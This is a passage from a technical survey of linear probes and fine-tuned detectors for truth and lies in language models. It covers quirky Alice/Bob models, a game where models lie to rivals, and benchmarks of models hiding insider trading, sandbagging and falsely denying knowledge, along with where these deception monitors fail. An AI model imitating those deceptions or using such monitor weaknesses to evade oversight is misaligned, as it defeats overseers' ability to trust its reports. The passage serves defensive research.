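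Mallen and colleagues therefore compare each probe with a floor and a ceiling, both measured against the truth at the last layer. The floor is the AUROC on Bob prompts of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers. The ceiling is the AUROC on Alice prompts of a probe trained to predict the true ones. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

PGR = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In the hardest test, the probe trains only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and faces the hardest quarter of Bob's. Averaged over models and datasets, the floor was 0.53, the ceiling was 0.87 and the best probe had an AUROC of 0.79, so

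PGR = (0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) = 0.26 / 0.34 ≈ 0.76

The published figure is 75% because the researchers used unrounded values. A PGR of 0 means the probe is no better a guide to the truth than Bob's answers.

PGR becomes unstable when the floor and ceiling are close together. For the question about capitals, they were 0.89 and 0.93, so the best probe's PGR of −103% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.85, which is about 0.04 below the floor. To limit this problem, Mallen and colleagues average the AUROCs before calculating the ratio.

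### Supervised and unsupervised probes

The table shows average PGR in per cent. In the first column of results, only the name changes between training and testing. In the second, the questions are also harder in testing. In the third, the unsupervised methods are trained on unlabelled questions of every difficulty, with both names, and tested on Bob's hard questions.

| Probe | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy to Bob's hard | All data to Bob's hard |
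|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on pairs | 89 | 75 | – |
| Difference in means on pairs | 85 | 72 | – |
| Logistic regression on single prompts | 81 | 68 | – |
| Difference in means on single prompts | 76 | 69 | – |
| CCS | 66 | 54 | 15 |
| Top component | 66 | 54 | 36 |

Logistic regression on contrast pairs did best in both tests. For CCS, a PGR of 54% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71, and 15% to about 0.58.

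The last column weakens a central argument for unsupervised probes. Burns suggested that researchers could include hard questions in the training data, because CCS needs no labels. Including them made CCS much worse here, even though the researchers used true labels to choose its sign. Mallen and colleagues conclude that these methods get no direct benefit from being unsupervised. They don't identify the cause, but Bob's answers are a plausible one. His answers can satisfy the CCS loss as well as the truth can, and adding Bob prompts to the training data probably makes those answers more prominent.

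Probes from CCS and the top-component method rarely switched to following the model's output, so their scores on Alice's easy questions were a good guide to their scores on Bob's hard ones. Supervised probes were much less predictable, and some that did well on Alice prompts failed on Bob prompts. Mallen and colleagues note that a method combining the accuracy of supervised probes with the predictability of the other two methods would be valuable.

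These results come from one prompt template per dataset. On Mistral 7B, the researchers also used a mixture of at least ten templates that varied in style and sentence structure. In another version, the varied texts all ended with the question "Is the statement factually correct?" The table gives PGR in per cent for probes trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones.

| Probe | One template | Mixed templates | Mixed, with a standard question |
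|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on pairs | 87 | 83 | 65 |
| CCS | 67 | −1 | 52 |
| Top component | 59 | 6 | 64 |

With mixed templates, CCS and the top-component method lost almost all of their advantage over Bob's answers, while the supervised probe barely changed. The model's own performance wasn't significantly worse, so the varied wording hadn't simply confused it. The test covered only one model, but the result fits the experiments with "Banana" and "Shed", in which an irrelevant variation in the text displaced truth as the most prominent feature. The standard question restored most of what the unsupervised probes had lost, but lowered the supervised probe's score.

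In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) repeated the experiment on Mamba 2.8B, a recurrent network that carries a compressed memory from token to token, and on BTLM-3B, a transformer of similar size. In both models, probes trained on Alice's easy questions had AUROCs above 0.7 on Bob's hard ones. CCS and the top-component method again did worse when trained on all the data. Context-independent knowledge is therefore not limited to one architecture.

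### How hard the hard questions were

The easy-to-hard results look better than those of Poulis and colleagues, whose probes often failed when checking a statement took a few more steps. This may be partly because the hard questions here were not much harder for the models. The ceiling on Alice prompts was 0.89 across all difficulties and 0.87 for the hardest quarter of questions. Hard sums had larger numbers but still only one operation, whereas Poulis and colleagues added operations. Questions about cities counted as hard if the city had a small population, but population did not predict how well the models answered.

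A follow-up study, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), found that over 99% of the easy questions in a science dataset were labelled "true", while over 99% of the hard ones were labelled "false". If the original version of the dataset had a similar imbalance, a probe trained on its easy questions had almost no false examples to learn from. That might explain why the best probe recovered only 40% of the gap on this dataset.

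Mallen and colleagues also advise caution about their results for contrast pairs. They fine-tuned each model to produce an answer at the end of the prompt. To build a contrast pair, they added an answer to the prompt and read the activation at that added token, a position that the fine-tuning data did not cover. The results therefore depend on how the quirky model behaves there. Logistic regression on single prompts avoids this problem and still recovered 81% and 68% of the gap in the two tests, so the overall finding doesn't depend on contrast pairs. The same uncertainty would apply to using contrast pairs on other models.

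### Choosing a layer

All these scores depend on the layer from which the probe reads. In middle layers, logistic regression probes trained on Alice prompts usually gave the correct answer on Bob prompts, but in later layers they sometimes gave Bob's answer. A researcher can't choose the layer by checking the probe on Bob prompts, because in practice nobody would have the true labels for them. Mallen and colleagues instead use the earliest informative layer, which is the first one where the probe satisfies

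AUROC − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best AUROC at any layer − 0.5)

on held-out examples of the kind it was trained on. If the best AUROC is 0.90, the threshold is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.88. The rule selects the first layer that reaches 0.88, even if a later one does slightly better. The researchers adopted it partly because they had seen middle layers transfer well in the same models, so new models would be a fairer test.

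The late-layer activations on Bob prompts still contained the truth in readable form, although probes trained on Alice prompts often failed to detect it. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on Bob prompts with the true answers as labels, its AUROC at the last layer was 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 on Alice prompts.

### A game with allies and rivals

Jayabahu produced an extreme version of this late-layer failure, using the game in which a model should tell a secret bit to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. In the main experiments, the prompt sets a new code for each answer, such as K for 1 and L for 0, so a probe can't succeed by detecting one letter. Reinforcement learning rewarded the models for answering allies and rivals as the game requires.

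Jayabahu then fitted logistic regression probes to predict the true bit from the activation just before the answer. Some were trained on ally trials only, and others on both kinds of trial. The table gives their last-layer AUROCs on new rival trials.

| Model | Lies to rivals | Fitted on allies only | Fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, mean of three runs | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, adjusted training settings | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
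| Qwen2.5-14B, adjusted rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, same bit to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, same bit to every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the first three rows, probes fitted only on ally trials ranked almost all the rival trials backwards, while probes fitted on both kinds of trial ranked them perfectly. Reversing the sign of an ally-only probe would also rank the rival trials well, but it would reverse the ranking of ally trials too. In four of the reward-trained models, the cosine similarity between the ally-only and joint probes' directions at the last layer was between 0.53 and 0.59, so those joint probes were not just reversed copies of the ally-only ones. But Jayabahu did not keep the joint probes' scores on held-out ally trials, so the results don't establish that one probe worked for both roles.

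The last two rows come from models that failed to learn the game. They answered allies correctly but gave every rival the same bit, so their answers to rivals carried no information about the true bit, and about half were false by coincidence. The ally-only probes did not reverse on these models, even though the rules still required the opposite bit on every rival trial. This hints that the reversed probes in the other models were following the answer the model was about to give rather than the one the rules required. Jayabahu leaves the question open because the results don't include a direct comparison on trials where a model departs from the required answer.

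The joint probes' improvement over the ally-only probes may come partly from having more training data. The joint probes had about 700 training examples and the ally-only probes about 350, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal amounts. The additional examples were rival trials labelled with the true bit. The prompt also states the bit outright, so the probes with perfect scores may only be reading a copy that the model retained.

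To address the second problem, Jayabahu wrote a version in which the model has to work out the bit. A prompt might say that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. In a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to deceive rivals, a joint probe was at chance up to layer 16 and perfect by layer 24. When the prompt stated the bit, a probe on the reward-trained Gemma could read it by layer 4. The delay suggests that the joint probe detected the result of a computation, not a copied token.

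But this version did not reproduce the strong reversal. The model lied on 54.5% of rival trials and answered only 73.3% of ally trials correctly. The ally-only probe's AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.551 across the sampled layers. Three attempts to train a model on this version by reinforcement learning failed. The strong reversal therefore comes only from prompts that reveal the bit.

### Refitted and frozen probes

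Fitting a new probe for every prompt or model can create differences that a single probe would not show. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 different instructions about how to treat rivals, without changing its weights, and used one instruction as the reference. For each of the other 14, a new probe was fitted on ally trials, and the probes' AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. This range could be interpreted as evidence that some instructions reversed how the model represents the bit.

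A single probe fitted under the reference instruction and left unchanged had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same trials. The largest gap was between 0.080 for the refitted probe and 0.986 for the frozen one, although the two had been indistinguishable on held-out ally trials. The model's behaviour doesn't explain the spread in the refitted probes' AUROCs either. Under two of the instructions, it lied to rivals at almost the same rate (80.3% and 80.5%), but the refitted probes had AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.080.

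Freezing a probe is sometimes the worse choice. On the reward-trained Gemma, frozen joint probes fitted on prompts that stated the bit had AUROCs as low as 0.282 when the model had to infer it, while refitted probes reached 1.000 by layer 24. A frozen probe can fail because the model represents the bit along a different direction in the new task, but refitting can change what the probe measures from one condition to the next. Jayabahu recommends reporting both.

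### Why one study finds truth and the other a reversal

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because their main numbers come from different layers. Mallen and colleagues read the earliest informative layer, while Jayabahu's scores for ally-only probes come from the last layer. In earlier layers, those probes also ranked rival trials correctly. In one Gemma run, their AUROC on rival trials had dropped to 0.354 by layer 26 of 42 and was 0.008 at layer 27. In the Llama model that lied to every rival, the AUROC reached 1.000 only at layers 10 to 13 of 32 and was 0.000 by layer 18. The model uses the last-layer activation just before the answer to choose its next token, so it makes sense that the coming answer is prominent there.

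A rule for choosing layers may still fail. The ally-only probe worked perfectly on Llama only within a narrow range of layers, and the earliest layer that looks good on ally trials could lie outside that range.

The contrast looks larger because the results are scored differently. On rival trials, a probe that follows the prescribed answer has an AUROC of 0 for the true bit. Mallen and colleagues' PGR figures include questions that Bob answers correctly, so a probe that followed Bob would score about 0.53 on average. Scoring only rival trials is like grading the hemisphere probe on New York and Sydney alone instead of on all four cities.

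The use of contrast pairs could also matter, because these probes read the added answer token rather than the point just before the model chooses an answer. It can't be the whole explanation, because logistic regression at the end of the prompt also transferred well from Alice to Bob. Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to be the cause. Using a simpler version of the game without letter codes, Jayabahu compared eight pairs of models, each made up of a reward-trained model and an instructed one that behaved identically. The ally-only probe had an AUROC of 0.000 at the last layer for both models in every pair.

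Layer is therefore the best-supported explanation, but the tasks differ too. Most of Bob's questions require a model to recall a fact, judge a text or do a sum, while the main version of the secret-bit game requires it to copy a value from the prompt and sometimes flip it. Neither study tested the other's task, so it isn't clear whether a model that had to recall facts, and lied about them as consistently as the reward-trained Gemma lies, would show the same sharp reversal.

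### Planted errors and natural ones

Real errors rarely come with a label like "Bob". Johnston and colleagues gave Alice and Bob 16 alternative names each to test how much this label matters to anomaly detectors, which flag activations unlike those from trusted examples. Mallen and colleagues had reported that such detectors could tell Bob prompts from Alice prompts with an AUROC of 0.95. With more names, detection on Mistral 7B got worse or stayed about the same on all but one dataset, which suggests that the detectors had partly relied on the name. This problem affects truth probes less, because every Bob prompt in the original data has the same name, so the name can't help a probe rank one above another. However, a fixed name may make it unusually easy for a model to keep the two sets of answers separate.

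Mallen and colleagues doubt that their finding extends to every natural case. Fine-tuning probably overwrote some of each model's existing circuitry, and the two characters' answers did not have to compete with much other knowledge for the model's capacity. They also describe a more worrying case, in which a model always uses a process that doesn't track truth but happens to give correct answers to every question people can check. Such a model would have no separate truthful context on which to train a probe.

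How a model acquires an error also affects what a probe can find. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on tens of thousands of synthetic documents that presented a false claim as fact, for instance that cakes normally bake at 450 °F. The model often came to represent such claims much as it represented genuine knowledge, except when they contradicted basic knowledge about the world, as did the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Quirky models, by contrast, learn the right answers alongside the wrong ones, so the right answers remain available to a probe. If a model has learned a plausible falsehood from its training data, a probe that accurately reads what the model has learned may classify the falsehood as true.

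In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) argue that a model trained to say something false may not be lying, because it may have learned a reflex without believing that what it says is false. They found limited evidence of such beliefs in most of the existing models they surveyed. This concern matters more for lie detectors than for the Alice and Bob experiments, which only need the right answer to be present in the activations.

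Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models that reveal a belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their replies. For example, one type of model treats the user as a woman when translating into French but replies that it doesn't know the user's gender. The table shows how two probes performed on these models and on models that lied because of a prompt. Balanced accuracy is the average of a probe's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest replies.

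| What the probe learned from | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual statements after instructions to be honest or deceptive | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| The model's yes-or-no reply when asked whether it lied | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

AUROC fell less than balanced accuracy, so the decline was partly due to thresholds that no longer suited the trained models. The probes' performance also depended on the subject of the lies. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt instead of training to produce lies about the user's gender, the first probe was still close to chance, but the second had a balanced accuracy of 0.85. Training therefore seems to have caused the second probe's decline on these lies, while the first probe did poorly with or without training. Even the trained models may not resemble ones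 that start to lie by themselves, because the researchers trained them on replies that a prompt had produced.

Censored models are closer to natural cases because the researchers studying them did not introduce the errors. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, used two Qwen3 models that often make false claims about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests but sometimes answer correctly. They trained probes on pairs in which the same true statement appeared twice, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. These probes could distinguish truthful from untruthful replies about the censored topics.

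Asking the censored model to judge the reply, as if another model had written it, worked better than the probe on Qwen3-32B and about equally well on the smaller model. The researchers chose the layer and the wording of the training instructions partly by checking the probes on other questions about the same topics, which someone looking for unknown falsehoods couldn't do. Censored replies may differ from truthful ones in tone as well as accuracy, so the probes may succeed partly by detecting evasive or official-sounding language.

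## Tests on lies that models tell under instruction or pressure

In most of the tests so far, the probe classified text that the model had not written. A lie detector has to classify replies that a model writes itself for a purpose, such as hiding a broken rule. For example, a model working as a share trader might buy shares on a secret tip, then tell its manager that it relied on public market trends. This reply is longer than a statement like "Cats are reptiles", and parts of it may be true. Whether it is a lie depends on what the model did and knew, which can't be looked up in an encyclopaedia. A probe trained on short statements therefore faces a change of topic, wording and model behaviour at once.

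### Training on an instruction to deceive

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, tried to detect the intention to deceive rather than the falsehood itself. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, explain that the two texts in each of the earlier study's pairs differ only in the instruction. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers insert the same factual statement as the model's reply to both.

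The probe is a logistic regression trained to predict which instruction came before the text. Its training data leaves out the last five tokens of each statement, so it might include "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the sentence true or false.

The training data contain no lies that the model chose to tell. "The model intends to deceive", "the prompt mentions deception" and "the model is playing a dishonest character" all give the same labels, so this is another case of aliasing. Testing a probe on lies about a new topic can't show which of these it detects. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports probes trained on a small Qwen model's lies about one topic (geography, science or history), and every probe transferred perfectly to the other two. But all the lies followed the same role-play prompt, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions. Nyoma acknowledges that the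 probes may have detected the prompt.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on much more varied material, including the share-trading scenario and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. Natarajan and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.96 on such datasets, which is impressive for a probe trained on unfinished sentences about simple facts. However, the probe sometimes gave high scores to completely honest replies.

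### What a high AUROC leaves out

Someone using a probe as an alarm needs to know what fraction of lies it catches at an acceptable rate of false alarms. Suppose the scores of honest and deceptive replies follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the deceptive mean is *s* standard deviations higher. A threshold that flags 1% of honest replies is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, so the probe catches Φ(*s* − 2.33) of the lies. Its AUROC is Φ(*s*/√2), by the formula that Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte used.

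| AUROC | Lies caught when 1% of honest replies cause an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 13% |
| 0.90 | 30% |
| 0.96 | 56% |
| 0.99 | 83% |

Real probe scores may not follow bell curves, so researchers have to measure the catch rate directly. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues re-implemented the probe, they could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in how the released code set the threshold. After they corrected the mistake, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

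The code had set the threshold so that 1% of the tokens in honest replies scored above it, although the probe judges a reply by the average score of its tokens. This gives long replies too much weight in setting the threshold. Suppose there are 100 honest replies, 98 with 200 tokens each and two with five, and the two short ones have the highest scores. Their ten tokens are about 0.05% of the total, so a threshold that flags 1% of tokens could flag both short replies, which are 2% of all replies.

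Even if a probe's false-alarm rate really is 1%, most of its alarms can be false when lies are rare. Among a million replies containing 1,000 lies, the corrected probe would catch 732 lies and raise about 9,990 false alarms, so only about 7% of its alarms would be correct.

The rate also depends on which honest replies the researchers use. Many studies set the threshold using answers to ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset. Honest replies in unusual situations may score much higher, and Natarajan and colleagues found that the probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

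### One method on ten datasets

Natarajan and colleagues trained probes by this method on Gemma 2 9B and tested them on ten datasets of the model's own replies. Some of the datasets came from MASK, a benchmark in which a model is asked for a fact in a neutral setting and then given a reason to lie about it. Besides the general instructions about honest and deceptive people, they wrote instructions for 16 specific kinds of deception, such as concealment and lying under pressure. The table gives AUROC.

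| Test data | General instructions | Best specific instructions |
|---|---|---|
| A game in which the prompt asks the model to lie | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation, from MASK | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Known facts, from MASK | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Mean of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

One example may explain why the general probe ranked the known facts partly backwards. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson whose job is to protect the company, and a customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before two crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the general probe flags the reply as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that this probe may flag honest answers as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie.

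The last column is an upper limit, because the researchers used each dataset's labels to choose the best instructions for it. When they used a small validation sample to choose a single probe for all ten datasets, the mean was only 0.721. The matches between instructions and datasets are not entirely due to chance, though. When the researchers split each dataset in half, the best of the 16 probes on one half was also the best on the other in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance. Cooney and colleagues also tried the more varied instructions, on other models, and the median balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81.

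Probes trained on the test datasets had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore differed between lies and honest replies, although these probes could also have used shortcuts specific to a dataset.

Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of instructions accounted for 71% of the variation in AUROC across 2,000 probes, while the choice of layer accounted for only 3%. They conclude that the probes detect deceptive intent. However, the same result would be expected if the probes detected traces of the instructions, since the instructions are the only difference between the two texts in a training pair. The effect of layer may also be small because they tried only three layers.

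### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built a larger test, *Liars' Bench*, from 72,863 lies and honest replies that four models produced. Its seven datasets differ in whether the lie is about the world or the model itself, and in whether the prompt encourages it. Two use models trained to lie. For the other five, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) list the AUROCs of the benchmark's instruction-pair probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in *The Geometry of Lies*. They also trained a probe in the same way at the model's middle layer.

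| What the model does | Benchmark's probe, layer 20 | Same method, layer 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Lies about itself in a game | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Follows an instruction to deceive | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Hides that it traded on a secret tip | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Gives a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.12 | 0.94 |

Neither layer's probe works on all five kinds of lie. The layer 20 probe reverses the ranking on the false denials. The layer 40 probe corrects this but reverses the ranking on insider trading. Both probes are nearly perfect on the first two rows, so checking only those would have missed these failures.

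A probe with a high AUROC can still fail as an alarm. The layer 40 probe in the last row had an AUROC of 0.94, yet it caught none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flags 1% of Alpaca replies. It usually scored the lies higher than the honest replies in the same dataset, but all the lies scored below the threshold.

Even the ranking may reflect wording more than honesty. In 125 of those 139 lies, the model says something like "I do not know the answer", whereas in most of the honest replies it says that it does know. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge, which uses no activations, gives an AUROC of 0.92. To control for this, Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all consist of the same sentence. The layer 40 probe's AUROC on these was 0.78.

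A language model that reads the conversation was the best detector on the benchmark overall, but it couldn't detect the false denials. Nothing in the text of these denials shows whether the model that wrote them knows the answer, so a method that reads activations would be especially useful for detecting them.

### Training on lies the model told itself

The instruction pairs are off-policy, because the researchers wrote the replies and fed them to the model. In deployment, a probe would judge on-policy text, which the model generates itself. Al Zami and colleagues cite *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (Kirch, Dower and colleagues, 2026) as finding that probes generalise worse when trained on text the model did not generate.

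Al Zami and colleagues also trained a second probe on 3,285 of Llama's own replies, about half of them lies. Its mean AUROC on the five datasets was 0.88, compared with 0.78 for the probe trained on instruction pairs. On Gemma-3-27B, a probe trained on the model's own lies reached 0.86, compared with 0.78. These results support using on-policy data, but it may not explain the whole gain, because the two training sets also differed in size and in the situations they covered.

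More capable models may also be easier to monitor, at least when a prompt tells them to lie. Cooney and colleagues trained instruction-pair probes on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and the probes were generally more accurate on models that scored higher on a capability index. Three other kinds of detector showed the same trend. The tests used trivia questions and gave the models many motives for lying, but the trend may not hold for lies that models learn in training.

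### Keeping only some components

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried to improve transfer by restricting what a probe can use. They trained probes on role-playing scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on sandbagging and on two versions of the insider-trading scenario.

Yoo and Skapars first found the 100 principal components that accounted for the most variation in the role-play activations. For each component, they gave a language model the eight role-play examples with the highest scores and the eight with the lowest, and had it describe the difference between them and rate how likely that difference was to generalise. They kept the 19 components rated 6 out of 10, the highest rating given, in each of two runs. This selection used no examples from the test scenarios. They then trained a new probe on those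 19 components alone.

For comparison, they also chose components by searching for those that gave the best results on labelled test data. The table gives AUROC.

| Test data | Whole activation | Chosen by description | Chosen with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The description method achieved 78% of the possible gain on the insider-trading reports and 25% on sandbagging. On the other version of insider trading, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, so little improvement was possible.

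The probes in the last column learned their weights only from role-play, so the role-play data were enough to train a good detector given the right components. The ordinary probe had relied most on components that did not transfer. Choosing the components that best separated lies from honest replies in the test data did not reliably help, and produced worse-than-chance results on sandbagging.

Choosing components by reading their descriptions is promising because it doesn't require examples of the lies one hopes to catch. However, Yoo and Skapars used only one model, one layer and one training dataset, and didn't test whether the selected components affect the model's behaviour.

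### Directions for personas and for knowledge

Al Zami and colleagues built on a method by Mahadik and Skapars that uses personas instead of labelled lies. A model answers questions while playing deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact checker. The persona direction is the difference between the model's mean activations for the deceptive characters and for the honest ones.

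The published characters mostly lie by controlling what they disclose. At layer 20, the direction derived from them ranked Llama's false denials backwards, so the researchers added four characters who falsely claim not to know something and six honest ones.

They also built a knowledge direction. They put the same reply, a denial of knowledge, after 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. The denial is false in the first group, so those replies count as lies. The direction is again the difference in means between the two groups. Every reply has the same words, so the wording of the replies can't account for the difference. The table gives mean AUROC on each model's *Liars' Bench* datasets, with all probes reading the middle layer.

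| Model | Instruction-pair probe | Persona direction | Persona and knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.53 |

The persona direction did much better than the instruction-pair probe on Llama and Gemma, but not on the other two models. The combined detector did better than the instruction-pair probe on all four models, but was still close to chance on Qwen.

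In the test with identical sentences on Llama, the knowledge direction reached an AUROC of 0.793 and the persona direction reached 0.721. Of the random directions, 97.5% scored below 0.733, so only the knowledge direction passed the test. It also passed on Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies. The persona direction seems to respond mainly to how a reply is worded. The knowledge direction may respond to whether the model knows the answer, but the lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so it could also be detecting some difference between the questions.

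The combined detector did less well in other tests. On a separate collection of lies, the instruction-pair probe beat it on both Llama (0.971 against 0.960) and Gemma (0.932 against 0.625). The probe also had a higher mean score on eight datasets from an external competition (0.784 against 0.657). The researchers had designed the new characters after seeing the method fail on false denials, and the gain on Llama may not be specific to those characters. When they added randomly chosen characters to random persona directions, about one direction in six gained as much. When they set the threshold to flag 1% of each dataset's own honest replies, the persona direction caught 47% of Llama's lies and the combined detector caught 38%.

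### A comparison with fine-tuned detectors

A linear probe might fail to generalise because a weighted sum is too simple. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3 language models to read a conversation and answer whether the assistant had lied. These detectors are a useful comparison because they are not linear probes and can use the model's full ability to process text.

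The researchers collected lies from 12 settings, including sandbagging, flattery and false explanations of the model's own reasoning. They trained on half the types of lie. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types, but was only 0.70 to 0.75 on the other half, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning.

Combining more datasets did not help, although greater variety had improved Liu and colleagues' truth probes. Transfer seemed to depend on surface similarity. A detector trained on cases where a model denied being able to read ASCII art also worked when a model pretended to be bad at chess, but detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play.

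This makes it less likely that linearity is the main reason deception probes fail. It also suggests that on-policy training data are not enough, because Hopkins and colleagues trained mainly on lies that the models themselves had told. The much larger Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts and no fine-tuning, so the conversations often contained enough evidence to identify the lies.

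### When the label may be wrong

Researchers usually label a model's reply as a lie if it contradicts the answer the model gives to the same question in a neutral setting. Smith and colleagues argue that a model may contradict itself for several reasons other than lying.

A model that says something false may be acting on reflex rather than trying to deceive. For comparison, suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may intend to mislead its owner, or it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. One could test this by checking whether the dog changes its behaviour when its owner becomes sceptical. Researchers can run similar tests on a model by changing what the prompt implies about the other person's beliefs.

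The model may also treat the prompt as a request for fiction. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a secret service agent who has covered up a security breach, and the president asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a scene in which the agent snaps to attention and hides his adrenaline. MASK would count the false reassurance as dishonest, but an author who writes a lying character isn't trying to deceive the reader. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

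A third possibility is that the prompt changes what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. By contrast, Gemini almost always dropped its MASK characters when told to stop role-playing. A probe that classifies "I am Qwen" as sincere may therefore be right, even if the statement is labelled a lie.

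Wrong labels would lower the measured performance of even a perfect detector. Suppose a fraction *f* of the replies labelled as lies are sincere and have the same distribution of scores as the honest replies. The detector ranks each real lie above every honest reply, and ranks each sincere one above an honest reply half the time. Its AUROC is then

(1 − *f*) × 1 + *f* × ½ = 1 − *f*/2

If a quarter of the lies were mislabelled, the AUROC would be 0.875, and 60% would have to be mislabelled for it to fall to 0.70. Random errors of this kind can't push it below 0.5, so they can't explain the scores of 0.12 and 0.34 on *Liars' Bench*. Systematic errors could explain those scores. For example, a probe for deceptive intent might correctly give a low score to a false statement in a story, and a high score to a true statement intended to mislead.

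Labelling errors are common enough to matter. When Hopkins and colleagues asked GPT-5 to review their labels using all the available evidence, it changed about 25% of them. It changed 46% of the labels for cases in which a model may have favoured its own earlier answers. In many cases, the original labelling method counted any change of answer as a lie, including changes that were probably random.

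When a model writes down a plan to deceive someone, there is little doubt that it intends to. But a dataset labelled using such plans contains only lies that come with one, and a probe trained on it could learn to detect the written plan instead of the lie. Smith and colleagues suggest looking for actions that contradict what the model says. The share trader's purchase, for instance, is on record whatever the model tells its manager, although the model may still regard the episode as role-play.

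## Intervention experiments, and when a probe shows that a model represents truth

Calling a model's reply a lie assumes that the model in some sense believes something else. A probe's success may support only a weaker claim than this.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A probe can decode truth | accuracy on held-out examples that neither wording nor the probe's own flexibility can explain |
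| The same direction works on new data | a single probe, with its sign and layer fixed in advance, tested where truth and its rivals disagree |
| The model uses the direction | changes in activations along it alter the output as a change in truth value would |
| The model has something like a belief | use across many tasks, consistent answers to related questions, and behaviour that fits |

The table lists the claims from weakest to strongest, but evidence for a stronger claim doesn't always support the weaker ones. For example, a direction can change a model's answers on one topic but fail to classify statements on another.

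*Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) limits its claim to what the evidence supports. A probe distinguished coherent from incoherent text before the model wrote any verdict. It worked on new families of texts, and neither length nor vocabulary explained its success. The author does not conclude that the model has a concept of impossibility, which would also require generalisation to new rule systems, robustness across models and a causal role in the model's judgements.

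### Control tasks

Even decoding needs a check, because a flexible probe can learn a task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn on its own. In their main task, the probe used activations from an early language model called ELMo to label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always be labelled a verb. These labels follow no rule of grammar, so a probe has to memorise the label for each word.

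A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

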